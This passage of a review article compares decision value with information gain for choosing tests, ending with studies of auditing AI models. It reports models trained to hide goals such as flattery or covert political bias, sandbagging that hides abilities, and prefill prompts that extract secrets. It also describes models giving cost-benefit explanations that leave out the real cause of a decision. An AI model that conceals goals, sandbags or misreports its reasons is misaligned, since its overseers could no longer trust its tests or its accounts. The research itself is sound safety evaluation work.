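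The first experiment used records of more than 60,000 patients. In each round, the program chose one of 15 types of patient and learned the true diagnosis of one patient of that type. It had to find the best of five models for predicting cardiovascular disease, with a missed case counting three times as much as a false alarm. Most of the improvement came from using these unequal losses to decide which models to drop. Choosing patients by rescaled disagreement added a moderate gain. An evaluator who can improve only one part of her process might therefore do better to improve how she acts on results than how she chooses tests.

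They also varied the penalty for a missed case from 1 to 15 times that for a false alarm. The advantage over methods that ignored the decision grew with this ratio. Similarly, in the worked example, information gain misranked the two best tests only when a wrong release was much worse than a wrong hold.

In the second experiment, the program had to assign five jobs, such as translation and summarizing, among four language models, one of which was much stronger but could take only one job. People rated the models' work on 50 short texts from 1 to 5, and the program chose which kind of text to get ratings for next. The decision-focused method led to better assignments than methods that ignored the decision, even though those methods predicted the ratings well. This study uses the payoff from a decision about language models, but a wrong job assignment harms nobody.

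### Looking several experiments ahead

An earlier paper by a different Huang, *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design for Decision-Making* (Huang, Acerbi and colleagues, 2024), applied decision value to a whole series of experiments. It defines the decision utility gain of a result as the resulting change in the expected payoff of the best action. The average of this gain over possible results is the decision value of the next experiment. The gain from a single result can be negative. In the worked example, a flag from the broad screen makes the evaluator hold the agent, so her expected payoff falls from 4.5 units to 0. She is still better off knowing about the flag, because releasing the agent after it would have an expected payoff of −17.5.

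Huang, Acerbi and colleagues trained a neural network to propose the next experiment and predict the results of other experiments. Training rewarded the network for the gain from each experiment plus a discounted share of the gains from later ones. The network could therefore learn to propose an experiment that is useful only in combination with later ones, such as the first of two runs of the weak probe. Training takes a lot of computing, but the trained network can propose an experiment almost immediately.

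In one simulation, the network selected which past patients' records to look at, then had to choose the best of four treatments for a new patient. Over 100 new patients, it chose the right treatment significantly more often than five other methods, including one designed to gain information about which decision was best. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the selection rule, because the network had been trained on many simulated problems and could plan ahead, while the other methods had no such training.

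In another experiment, the method had to find three good settings for a machine-learning program in 50 trials. It did best on all four sets of problems, and its lead was especially clear in the first ten trials. It was compared with standard optimization methods, most of which already search for high payoffs, so this result provides little evidence about information gain.

All four teams tested their own methods. In many of their simulations, the program that chose the experiments used the correct model of how results arise. Go and colleagues, for instance, used the same epidemic and drug models to generate the data and to choose the measurement. Huang, Acerbi and colleagues warn that a wrong model, or payoffs that change after training, could make their network perform worse.

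An evaluator of AI systems has to estimate hit rates and false-alarm rates, and if her estimates are far off, she may choose the worse test even when she uses the right rule. In the worked example, the broad screen is worth more than the trap scenario only if it catches at least 87% of harmful agents. If she believed it caught 95% and it really caught 50%, she would choose the screen and get 1.08 units instead of the trap scenario's 2.91.

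### Adaptive benchmarks for language models

Language-model developers run large benchmarks many times during training, so they have a strong reason to use fewer questions. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method from school exams in which the next question depends on the answers so far.

They first used the results of 102 language models to estimate two properties of each question: its difficulty b and its discrimination a, which is how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability. If θ is a model's ability, the chance of a correct answer is

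p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The program then picks the question with the highest Fisher information at the current estimate of ability:

Fisher information = a² p(1 − p)

Fisher information measures how precisely an answer would determine a model's ability near the current estimate. For a question with a = 1, it is 0.25 if the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly, but only 0.0475 if the chance is 95%. Choosing questions by Fisher information therefore gives harder questions to stronger models.

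Hofmann and colleagues tried this on six models at many stages of their training, using six benchmarks. To check whether the scores measured a real capability, they used a model's rank on one benchmark to predict its rank on another benchmark of the same capability. The average errors in rank were:

| Number of questions | Random questions, scored by accuracy | Random questions, scored by estimated ability | Adaptive questions |
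|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| 50 | 15.2 | 11.1 | 8.8 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |

Fifty adaptively chosen questions predicted ranks slightly better than 500 random questions scored by accuracy, but adaptive selection accounts for only part of the improvement. With ten questions, changing the scoring method reduced the error by 5.9 ranks, and choosing the questions adaptively reduced it by another 4.0. With 500 questions, adaptive selection made almost no difference to the ranks.

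Adaptive selection had a larger effect on the stability of the scores. With 500 questions, scores fluctuated less than half as much from one stage of training to the next as they did with random selection. Adaptively selected sets of 100 questions from MMLU, a benchmark of general knowledge, also contained fewer questions with known labeling errors, an average of 0.01 compared with 0.75 in randomly selected sets.

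The method works poorly for a model stronger than all those used to estimate the questions' difficulty. The program treats all questions that none of the earlier models could answer as equally difficult, because it has no data to distinguish them. Hofmann and colleagues therefore recommend updating the estimates regularly. The problem would be worst for the newest models, which are also the ones awaiting a release decision.

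The calculation does not include the payoffs of the release decision. The program can stop early once its ability estimate is precise enough to separate neighboring models on a leaderboard, which took around 20 questions at the start of one model's training and over 80 midway through. A developer who only wanted to know whether a model was below some dangerous level of ability might be able to stop much sooner, if the model was so far below that level that no plausible further answers could change the decision.

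### Repeating prompts with uncertain results

A language model can respond differently to the same prompt, so evaluators often need to run it several times. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to decide which prompt to repeat next.

They consider a set of prompts and a required pass rate, such as a 95% chance of refusing a harmful request. The quantity they want to estimate is the number of prompts whose true pass rate exceeds the requirement. If qₘ is the current probability that prompt m does so, the variance of this number is

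Σₘ qₘ(1 − qₘ)

The program runs the prompt expected to reduce this variance most. Suppose the required pass rate is 50% and all pass rates were considered equally likely before testing. One prompt has passed once and failed once, while another has passed all five of its runs. Another run of the first prompt would reduce the variance by 0.035 on average, 96 times as much as another run of the second.

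The program looks for uncertainty about the pass rate, which is different from uncertainty about the next response. If a prompt has passed in 50 of 100 runs and the required rate is 95%, the next response is as unpredictable as a coin toss, but another run would be almost useless because the pass rate is clearly too low.

Kher and colleagues compared this method with giving every prompt the same number of runs. The method needed 43–44% fewer responses on two benchmarks for AI agents, one with simulated household tasks and one with questions that require web searches. It needed over 50% fewer on a benchmark that compares two models' answers. The absolute savings are largest for agents, whose runs can involve many steps and cost much more than a single answer.

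The method helped little on JailbreakBench, which tests whether a model refuses harmful requests. The model behaved the same way on nearly all of the 100 prompts, so the program had few uncertain cases to concentrate on. This benchmark is the closest of the four to a safety test, and many safety tests of well-trained models may give similarly uniform results.

Because it uses a required pass rate, the method is somewhat closer to supporting a decision than one that estimates an average score. But the evaluator doesn't specify the loss from a wrong release or a wrong hold, and the program may keep testing after the decision is settled. Suppose a developer will hold a model back if even one harmful prompt has a refusal rate below 95%. Once one prompt has clearly fallen short, further runs can't change the decision, but the program would still test the remaining prompts because it is designed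 to find how many fall short.

### Auditing a model through its replies

Customers who use a language model over the internet can't see which model answers them. A provider could advertise one model and send some requests to a cheaper one. *Betting against the simulator* (Bortolato, 2026) tests a way to detect this substitution with as few queries as possible.

The auditor has her own copy of the advertised model. For each prompt, she gets one reply from the provider and eight from her copy. A program scores all nine replies by how likely each is to come from something other than the advertised model. She then places an imaginary bet, which multiplies her stake by nine times the provider's share of the total score. If the provider is honest, the nine replies are interchangeable and her stake stays the same on average. If the provider is using a substitute, its reply tends to score higher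 and her stake tends to grow. She starts with a stake of 1 unit and raises an alarm if it ever reaches 20. An honest provider has at most a 1 in 20 chance of triggering the alarm, however long she continues and however she chooses the prompts.

The prompts ask for random output, such as a color, a number from 1 to 100 or the results of coin flips, because a substitute may produce some answers more often than the advertised model does. To choose the next prompt, the auditor calculates how fast her money has grown on each one and adds a bonus for prompts she has seldom used. She also gives every prompt at least a tenth of the queries.

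Bortolato tried this with real replies from small language models and simulated the provider's choice of which model to use. Choosing prompts adaptively took 8% to 61% fewer queries than choosing them at random. The auditor learned to ask for a color more often because the models differed most on that prompt.

The auditor's prior suspicions mattered at least as much as the choice of prompts. When Bortolato trained the scoring program beforehand on a suspected substitute, it detected the substitutes after 23 to 50 queries. Programs that had to learn during the audit needed 36 to 218. But in one test, the provider used the advertised model with altered settings that made its common answers more common. The program trained in advance never detected this change, while the others detected it in every run, after 78 to 130 queries.

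An evaluator who lists an AI system's possible goals runs the same risk, because a test aimed at a listed goal may find it quickly but miss an unlisted one. Bortolato found that splitting the stake equally between a program trained in advance and one that learned during the audit avoided most of the loss. The combination was within 16 queries of the faster program when the provider used a substitute, and it detected the altered settings after 95 queries.

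The auditor chooses prompts to gather evidence against the advertised model as fast as possible, without taking her losses into account. The 5% limit on false alarms also stays the same however much harm a wrong accusation would do. The audit would have no decision value for a customer who would keep using the service whichever model was answering, even if it needed only one query.

### Deciding when to stop testing

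The thresholds for approving a system can also determine how much testing it gets. *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) applies this idea to programs that land a simulated aircraft.

A landing counts as safe only if it meets every requirement, including limits on speed, angle and distance from the target. After each batch of landings, the researchers calculate the probability that the program's true rate of safe landings is high enough. They approve the program if this probability is above an upper threshold, reject it if it is below a lower one, and otherwise run more landings.

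This distinguishes a short perfect record from a long one. Suppose the required rate of safe landings is 95% and every rate was equally likely before testing. After 10 safe landings out of 10, the probability that the program meets the requirement is only 43%. After 200 out of 200, it is above 99.99%.

Jiang and Yang also point out that a program trained to earn a high score in simulation can land safely less often than one with a lower score. An evaluator who tested for the score would then be measuring the wrong quantity, and running more landings would only make her more confident in that measurement.

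Their two thresholds resemble those that Pauker and Kassirer proposed for medical tests. An evaluator could derive both thresholds for a release decision from the losses and the cost of another test. She would still need a way to choose among different tests, because the landing procedure only repeats a single test.

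## Experiments on how people and AI models choose tests

The programs in those simulations followed their selection rules exactly, but an evaluator who chooses tests by judgment may follow neither rule. Psychologists have studied such choices in experiments where they set the probabilities and payoffs, so they knew which choice was best. One recent study gave AI models a similar choice.

### One look before deciding

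In *Information search with situation-specific reward functions*, Meder and Nelson (2012) had volunteers in Berlin sort pictures of plankton into two species. The specimens differed in two features, such as the eye and the claw, and each feature had two forms. During training, the volunteers saw both features and learned over hundreds of trials which combinations tended to belong to which species. The researchers then hid the features. On each of ten trials, a volunteer could uncover one feature before naming the species, much like an evaluator who has time for one test before deciding whether to release or hold an AI agent.

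Some volunteers earned €2 for every correct answer. Others earned more for correctly naming X than for correctly naming Y, and nobody lost money for a mistake. Meder and Nelson searched by computer for sets of probabilities at which one feature, A, would improve accuracy more, while the other, R, would earn more under the unequal rewards. They used two such sets, which they called environments. The unequal rewards were €2 for X and €1 for Y in Environment 1, and €2 for X and €0.20 for Y in Environment 2. In Environment 2, a volunteer should therefore have answered X whenever its probability was above 1/11, the same as the release threshold in the worked example.

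In Environment 2, 36% of specimens belonged to X. Specimens with one form of R were always Y, and those with the other form were about equally likely to be X or Y. A volunteer with unequal rewards should therefore have answered Y after seeing the first form and X after seeing the second. Feature A separated the species better, because one form lowered the probability of X to 9.0% and the other raised it to 71%. But 9.0% is so close to the threshold of 9.1% that both answers paid almost the same after that form, so uncovering A was worth almost nothing.

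The published probabilities are enough to calculate both criteria:

| | Environment 1, feature A | Environment 1, feature R | Environment 2, feature A | Environment 2, feature R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected information gain | 0.05 bits | 0.11 bits | 0.32 bits | 0.22 bits |
| Decision value, equal rewards | €0.16 | €0.01 | €0.36 | under €0.01 |
| Decision value, unequal rewards | under €0.01 | €0.12 | under €0.01 | €0.06 |

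Meder and Nelson designed the study so that accuracy and reward would conflict. When rewards are unequal, expected information gain and decision value disagree only in Environment 2, because both favor R in Environment 1. When rewards are equal, the two criteria disagree only in Environment 1.

They ran three experiments, and counted how many volunteers preferred A:

| How volunteers learned the probabilities | Equal rewards | Unequal rewards |
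|---|---|---|
| Training with feedback on accuracy | 27 of 39 (69%) | 28 of 38 (74%) |
| Training with unequal rewards | 2 of 23 (9%) | 0 of 20 |
| Reading a description | 11 of 22 (50%) | 12 of 19 (63%) |

In the first experiment, 80 of 91 volunteers learned the species well enough to continue. The only feedback during training was whether each answer was right. When the researchers then announced unequal rewards, most volunteers still uncovered A, although uncovering R would have earned them more.

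In Environment 2, 14 of 18 volunteers with unequal rewards chose A, which offered more information but less value than R. In Environment 1, 14 of 20 also chose A, although R was better by both criteria. A preference for accuracy explains both results, while a preference for information explains only the result in Environment 2. The experiment therefore shows that people may not adjust their choice of test when the payoffs change, but not that they choose by expected information gain.

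For the second experiment, Meder and Nelson trained 80 new volunteers with points that matched the unequal rewards. Only 43 reached the required standard in the two hours available. Volunteers struggled to give the less likely answer when it earned more points, and one who failed explained, "It feels weird to be wrong." Of the 43 who passed, 20 kept the same unequal rewards, and all of them chose R. The other 23 switched to equal rewards, and 21 of them also chose R, although it then added almost nothing to their accuracy or earnings.

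In both experiments, most people chose the feature that would have been best under the rewards they had trained with. Meder and Nelson suggest that the volunteers had learned an order for checking the features and kept to it when the rewards changed. Risk aversion can't explain the choices in the second experiment, because under equal rewards, choosing R earned less on average and the earnings varied more.

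The volunteers in the first experiment also used their results poorly. When R left the two species about equally likely, those with unequal rewards should always have answered X, but they did so only 72% of the time. Those with equal rewards answered X 58% of the time, and the difference could have been due to chance. Wan and colleagues' simulations suggest that this second mistake may matter at least as much as the first.

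Most of the volunteers were students, and they had little money at stake. Choosing A instead of R on all ten trials would have cost a volunteer with unequal rewards about €1.20 in Environment 1 and €0.55 in Environment 2. An evaluator would have much more reason to work out the values. But she may have less practice than the volunteers in the second experiment, who could see what their answer had earned after every training trial, because she may never find out what goal a released system had.

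### Learning by experience and reading the numbers

An earlier study, *Experience matters* (Nelson, McKenzie and colleagues, 2010), directly compared accuracy with expected information gain. If every mistake is equally bad, a feature's decision value is the accuracy it adds. The study gave 129 students in San Diego a similar plankton task with no money at stake.

In one version, 70% of specimens belonged to a common species and the rest to a rare one. The students could uncover one of two features:

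- The first feature had a form found in 24% of the rare species and never in the common one. Seeing it should change the student's answer from common to rare. Uncovering this feature raises accuracy from 70% to 77.2% and gains 0.135 bits.
- The second had a form found in 57% of the common species and never in the rare one. Seeing it proves that the specimen is common, which the student would have guessed anyway. Not seeing it leaves the common species barely ahead, at 50.1%. Uncovering this feature gains 0.28 bits and adds nothing to accuracy.

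The second feature, like the oversensitive alarm in the worked example, mostly confirms what the student was already going to do. After training, 82% of students preferred the first feature, and the share was the same in another version with the same conflict. The typical student in each version uncovered the more useful feature on 97% of the 101 trials. In this setting, people's choices agreed with decision value rather than information gain.

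In a follow-up, two features each raised accuracy from 50% to 75%, but one provided 0.31 bits of information and the other 0.19. Even with accuracy equal, students showed no clear preference for the more informative feature, which only 12 of 22 preferred.

The result reversed when Nelson and colleagues described the same probabilities in words and numbers. In the two versions with a conflict, only 27% and 30% of students ranked the more accurate feature first. Among students who did both tasks, the choice after training didn't predict the choice from the description.

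Meder and Nelson's third experiment also used a written description. They gave the 43 people who had completed the second experiment the same probabilities and rewards in a story about alien species, with a €5 bonus for ranking the features correctly. These people had just spent up to two hours learning those probabilities, but as a group they showed no reliable preference for either feature.

An evaluator's position is closer to the written version, because she is likely to read a test's hit rate and false-alarm rate in a table without having watched the test run on hundreds of agents and later learned their goals. These experiments give her little reason to trust her first impression of which test is more useful. But if she has the numbers, she can calculate the decision value, which few of the students are likely to have done.

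People do sometimes respond to harms described in words. Meder and Nelson reanalyzed an older study in which Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked people to choose between equally valuable medical tests. In one case, the patient had a 25% chance of being ill, and failing to treat an ill patient was three times as bad as treating a healthy one. One test had a hit rate of 88% and a false-alarm rate of 28%, and the other had rates of 72% and 12%. People preferred the first test, which misses fewer ill patients, although the second gives slightly more information. When the chance of illness was 75% and unnecessary treatment was the worse mistake, they preferred the test with fewer false alarms.

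These choices fit a simple rule of avoiding the worst kind of error. An evaluator who followed this rule in the worked example would choose the broad screen, which happens to be the best test there. But the rule could also lead her to choose a test with so many false alarms that it isn't worth running. People didn't apply the rule consistently, since they had no clear preference in two other cases with unequal harms.

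### Paying for information that cannot be used

A stronger challenge to decision value is that some people want a test that can't affect what they do. *Heuristics and biases in diagnostic reasoning* (Baron, Beattie and Hershey, 1988) described a patient with about an 80% chance of having globoma. Otherwise she has popitis or flapemia. All three diseases are invented, and each has its own treatment, which doesn't work for the other two. A scan is always positive for popitis and always negative for flapemia. If she has globoma, either result is equally likely.

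Suppose popitis and flapemia each have a probability of 10%. A positive scan rules out flapemia and a negative one rules out popitis, but the probability of globoma stays at 80%. The doctor should treat the patient for globoma whatever the scan shows. The scan provides 0.2 bits of information but, like the flattery test, has no decision value.

Many people said they would order the scan even if it were costly. Baron and colleagues called this preference "information bias." Nelson and colleagues pointed out that expected information gain has the same bias, so whether the choice is a mistake depends on the criterion used to judge it.

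People might have wanted the scan because they assumed a real one would be useful somehow. *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty* (Bennett, Bode and colleagues, 2016) reports two experiments in which that assumption was less likely, each with 40 students and staff at the University of Melbourne. On every trial, participants had an even chance of winning 20 cents or nothing. While waiting for the outcome, they watched five cards turn over one by one. They could choose cards that revealed the outcome in advance or cards that meant nothing, and they knew that neither would change their chance of winning.

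The informative cards cost 0, 1, 3 or 5 cents, which the researchers deducted only if the participant won. Participants chose these cards on 44% of trials in the first experiment and 43% in the second, including trials where the cards were free. They chose them less often as the price rose, but some still chose them at 5 cents. Participants gave up 2.9% of the available winnings in the first experiment and 2.8% in the second. Always choosing the informative cards would have cost them about 11%, so they were limiting what they spent.

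The lottery is a coin toss, so the informative cards provide 1 bit of information, but their decision value is zero. Bennett and colleagues explain the choices as a dislike of uncertainty. A model that included this dislike fit 37 of the 40 participants in the first experiment better than one that valued information only for its use. They acknowledge that a liking for information would predict the same choices. They suggest that valuing information for its own sake may help people in ordinary life, where it is often too hard to calculate what information is worth. This resembles the argument for using expected information gain when an evaluator doesn't know which decisions her results will inform.

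The experiments show that wanting to know a result is poor evidence that the result will be useful. Participants spent only a few cents at a time, so the experiments can't show how much an evaluator would pay to satisfy her curiosity.

### Asking about the wrong thing

People can also choose badly when information is useful. Rischall, Hunter and colleagues (2023), in *Inefficient prioritization of task-relevant attributes during instrumental information demand*, showed 610 online participants pairs of lotteries. In one example, the first lottery pays 285 or 315 points and the second pays 140 or 260, with equal chances. The participant receives the sum of the two prizes and can look at one of them before acting.

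In one task, the participant had to guess whether the sum was above 500 points and got nothing if she was wrong. Looking at the second lottery is enough to guess correctly. If it pays 260, the sum is 545 or 575, and if it pays 140, the sum is 425 or 455. If she looks only at the first lottery, she still has an even chance of guessing wrong.

In another task, she could exchange the prize she had seen for that lottery's average. Exchanging a low prize gains 15 points in the first lottery and 60 in the second. Since she would see a low prize half the time, looking at the first lottery is worth 7.5 points on average and looking at the second is worth 30.

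In both tasks, participants should always look at the lottery whose prizes are further apart, regardless of which has the higher average. But most tended to look at the lottery with the higher average, which is the first one in this example. Only 11% ignored the averages and chose the lottery with the wider spread in both tasks.

Full information gain would not have helped them choose between the lotteries, because each has two equally likely prizes and looking at either one gives 1 bit of information about its prizes, however far apart those prizes are. Targeted information gain helps in the guessing task, where the second lottery provides 1 bit about whether the sum is above 500 and the first provides none. In the exchange task, the gap between the prizes matters directly, and decision value accounts for it.

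Rischall and colleagues also included a task in which participants could not use the information. Participants chose what to look at only slightly better when the information was useful. Among the 265 people who paid attention to the averages in every task, the share of looks at the wider lottery was typically 4 percentage points higher in the guessing task, and 6.4 points higher in the exchange task, than when the information had no use.

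The researchers suspect that many participants judged the lotteries by their visible features instead of working out what they would learn from each look. Participants took longer to guess after looking at the narrower lottery, which suggests they knew they were less sure. Some used the best strategy in one task and dropped it in the next. An evaluator could make a similar mistake by testing a system's most impressive ability when she can already predict the result.

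Again, mistakes cost participants very little. The researchers paid a bonus for one randomly chosen trial out of 126 in each task, at 2,000 points to the dollar. Always looking at the narrower lottery would have lowered a participant's expected bonus by 11 cents in the guessing task and about 1 cent in the exchange task. Some of the 610 participants also appeared to choose at random, perhaps because they weren't paying attention.

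### AI models offered a safety report

*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) tested whether AI models look for safety evidence before they act, using a set of 900 scenarios called SAFE. In each one, a model plays a professional about to deploy an AI system, such as a clinical director introducing an assistant for emergency triage. The model can read a safety report first or deploy at once. A successful deployment earns 100 points, a failure after launch loses 150, and canceling earns 0.

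The prompt gives the model three facts about the report:

- The probability that it contains a problem is 10%, 40% or 70%.
- The likely problem has one of four levels of severity, from a documentation error with no effect on users to systematic bias against a protected group.
- Reading it costs 0, 10, 30 or 60 points. In a fifth version, asking for the report triggers a review that may cancel the project.

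Tafveez also varied the field of work and whether the prompt offered a report directly, said that one might exist, or mentioned only background records. He ran two OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and o3, and two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, five times on each scenario. When the prompt offered a report directly, they chose to read it at these rates:

| Model | All scenarios | From lowest to highest severity | From 10% to 70% probability |
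|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96% | 85% to nearly 100% | Nearly 100% throughout |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 51% to 98% | 60% to 81% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68% | 39% to nearly 100% | 60% to 74% |
| o3 | 48% | 15% to 89% | 40% to 53% |

Severity had the largest effect. This fits decision value better than expected information gain, which ignores how serious a problem is. Severity may not explain all of this effect, since the most severe problem also involved a different kind of harm and a legal risk.

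The lowest severity level tests for information bias. The prompt describes a problem that needs no correction before launch, so finding it should not change the decision. Claude Opus 4.8 still asked for the report 85% of the time, which must include many cases where it had to pay. It may have requested the report to rule out something worse than the prompt suggested.

The effect of probability is harder to judge, because Tafveez didn't tell the models how likely a problem was to cause a failure. Suppose a serious problem always causes a failure and a sound system never fails. Let q be the probability of a problem. Deploying without reading the report then earns 100 − 250q points on average. Reading it and canceling if there is a problem earns an average of 100(1 − q), before any points are deducted for reading. The difference is 150q points in favor of reading, or 15 points at a probability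 of 10% and 105 at 70%.

At 10%, a model should pay for the report if it costs 10 points but not if it costs 30 or 60. At 70%, it should pay any of these prices. Counting the free report, it would read the report at two of the four prices at 10% and at all four at 70%, a rise of 50 percentage points. If only the two more serious kinds of problem justify canceling, the average rise over all four severities would be about 25 percentage points. The actual rises for the three models below the ceiling were 13 to 21 percentage points, which is below this benchmark but closer to it than the contrast with severity suggests.

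Tafveez also changed one fact at a time in selected scenarios where a model had skipped the report. Raising the probability to 70% made o3 read it in 9% of these cases, GPT-5.5 in 19%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 30% and Claude Opus 4.8 in 66%. Removing the cost made the models read it in 91% to 100% of cases. He chose the scenarios to find out whether a fact could change the decision, so these figures don't show how often it would in general.

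A separate test with 50 scenarios examined why the models skipped evidence. When background records were free to read and reading them had no consequences, all four models read them every time. Charging 60 points reduced the rate to 72% for Claude Opus 4.8, 33% for GPT-5.5, 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 18% for o3.

Tafveez then made the records free again but required the models to fix any problem they found, which might delay or cancel the project. The rate fell to 40% for o3 and 90% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and stayed at 100% for the other two. When he kept this requirement but didn't mention delay or cancellation, o3's rate rose to 86%. The threat to its payoff therefore seems to have deterred o3 more than the requirement did.

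But three of the four models asked for the report almost every time in the fifth version of the main scenarios, even though asking could itself lead to cancellation. Tafveez suggests that the mention of a mandatory review may have made reading the report look like a required step.

The models' explanations did not reliably reveal these influences. At least 92% of their explanations for reading or skipping the report compared costs and benefits. When Tafveez raised the probability of a problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned the higher figure in over 90% of its explanations but changed its decision in only 30% of cases. When he described vague background records as a possible report, 48% to 80% of the selected decisions changed, but the models mentioned the new description in only 20% to 68% of their explanations. If a company asked a model why it had skipped a test, the model could give a plausible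 answer that left out the real cause.

The study used short written exchanges in which only points were at stake, and no model had authority over a real release. The prompts told the models that evidence was available and how many points they would give up to get it, whereas an agent at work might first have to notice that something was missing. Because each scenario offered only one source of evidence, the study measures whether a model will check before it acts, but not whether it can pick the most useful of several tests.

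## Experiments on how well behavioral tests tell AI goals apart

Expected information gain and decision value both depend on a test's hit rate and false-alarm rate. An evaluator can't measure these rates on the system she is about to release, because she doesn't know its goal. Researchers therefore train models to have a hidden goal or secret that the researchers know, ask auditors to find it, and count the successes.

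### Audits of models with known hidden goals

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 game in which Samuel Marks and colleagues had four teams of people audit a model whose hidden objective was to get high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring. Three teams found the objective. People can't repeat such a game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, which can start afresh every time.

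They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to admit to these behaviors. The auditor chatted with a model, sometimes with the help of an extra tool, and then listed ten guesses. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. With 16 audits per model for each tool, the success rates included:

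| What the auditor could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat, plus many raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many prompts that make the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many answers whose first words the auditor's side supplies | 51.6% |
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus records from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a change to the model's internal activity meant to make it honest | 22.3% |

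The three best methods used a helper model to write the prompts. When the auditor wrote the prompts itself, the same techniques did no better than chat alone. A test's hit rate therefore depends on the prompt writer as well as the technique.

Audit success also depends on how the model was trained. Averaged over the tools, audits succeeded 51.3% of the time on models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training in concealment. Audits succeeded only 22.2% of the time on models that had learned from example conversations and received the stronger concealment training. On this harder group, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points. A harmful goal in a commercial system would probably not arise in either of these ways, and Sheshadri and colleagues warn that goals implanted by narrow training may be easier to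 find.

The auditor's success rate also varied widely between behaviors, which the average doesn't show. For models that defer to users who are wrong, the auditor succeeded in 41 of 64 audits with Petri's records, compared with 17 with chat alone. But for models that withhold information to protect animals, it succeeded in only 37 of 64 audits with the records, compared with 60 without them. An evaluator looking for a particular harmful goal needs the hit rate for that goal, because the average gives as much weight to finding flattery, which shows up in ordinary conversation, as to finding a secret loyalty.

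Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, tested narrower secrets by training models to conceal a secret word, an encoded instruction or the user's gender. The most effective methods supplied the first words of the model's answer, such as "My secret is", or made the model write the user's side of the conversation. These methods revealed the instruction and the gender over 90% of the time, though random guessing would have been right about the gender half the time. All the methods did poorly on the secret word when the auditor asked for it directly. The auditor also knew what kind of secret to look for, and an evaluator who didn't would probably do worse.

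The models may not have the behavior that researchers tried to give them. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a check on 13 of the smaller AuditBench models. A model passed if it showed its behavior in more than half of its responses to suitable prompts, and clearly more often than the ordinary model Qwen3-14B. Only seven passed. Including a model that rarely shows its supposed behavior makes the test's hit rate look too low, because an auditor has little to find.

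### False alarms on ordinary models

An auditor that must always list ten guesses will list ten even for a model with no hidden behavior. The main AuditBench results cover only models with a hidden behavior, so they give hit rates but not false-alarm rates. Cywiński and colleagues' study has the same limitation, because every model in it had a secret.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could find models that sandbag, meaning that they hide an ability during a test. One team prepared five models, two that sandbagged and three harmless ones included to see how often auditors would accuse them. The team gave some of the models distracting habits, such as using double negatives. A second team had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers by reading the models' answers, trying different prompts and examining their internal activity. It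 caught one sandbagger, missed the other and flagged all three harmless models.

The auditors then got 80 more hours and permission to train the models. They caught the sandbagger they had missed but still classified only two of the five models correctly, the same number they would have gotten right by flagging all five as sandbaggers. Taylor and colleagues say their sample is too small to estimate detection rates.

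Training on a single correct answer restored the full ability of every sandbagging model. It also improved some harmless models, so it gave false alarms when used as a test for sandbagging. But a developer that can easily train every model this way may not need to know which ones were sandbagging. A test that identified them would then have little decision value.

Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) report larger numbers in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*. They showed Claude Sonnet 4.5 some of a model's answers and asked it to describe the model's hidden goal or conclude that there was none. When a prompt forbade AuditBench models to deny having a goal, Claude identified at least the topic of a model's goal 38% of the time from three answers and 80% of the time from 20.

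But the ordinary model, Llama-70B, made up a goal, usually keeping users engaged, when it couldn't deny having one. After reading 50 of its answers, the auditor concluded only 8% of the time that it had no hidden goal. With two milder prompts, this rose to 49% and 53%. If any report of a hidden goal counts as a flag, the false-alarm rates were 92%, 51% and 47%.

These rates limit how strong a flag can be as evidence. Even if the auditor reported a goal for every model that had one, the first prompt would make it flag such a model only 1/0.92 = 1.09 times as often as an ordinary one. In the worked release decision, a flag had to be at least 1.9 times as likely from a harmful agent to change the decision. The milder prompts allow ratios of at most 1.96 and 2.13, which are barely enough. An evaluator might do better by ignoring vague goals about engagement, but she would then need to measure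 again how often each kind of model is flagged.

### Motives and values

A test may also be good at telling apart goals that don't matter to the decision. In *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, Starace and Soule (2026) had a small language model, Llama 3.1-8B, play characters in a simulated world. Each character had one of four motives (wealth, safety, exploration or speed) and one of nine belief systems from the game Dungeons & Dragons, ranging from "lawful good" to "chaotic evil". Separate programs then tried to infer each character's motive and belief system from its actions.

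The motive was identified 98–100% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing, but the belief system was identified only 34.0% of the time, compared with 11% by guessing. Inferring the motive recovered 1.95 of 2.00 bits, while inferring the belief system recovered 0.52 of 3.17 bits. A character that collects resources at every chance is probably after wealth, but one that helps a stranger may be kind or may expect a favor in return.

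An evaluator who chose tests by expected information gain would pick the motive test, which gives nearly four times as many bits. But for most release decisions, she would care more about whether the agent is willing to hurt people than whether it prefers speed to exploration. The motive could still matter for some uses, such as having a wealth-seeking agent manage other people's money.

The program detects harmful characters somewhat better than the 34% figure suggests. It identified the exact belief system of evil characters 43.0% of the time on average, and mistaking one kind of evil for another would still count as a hit, so its hit rate for evil in general is at least 43%. With the worked example's prior and payoffs, a test with a 43% hit rate could change the decision only if its false-alarm rate were below 23%.

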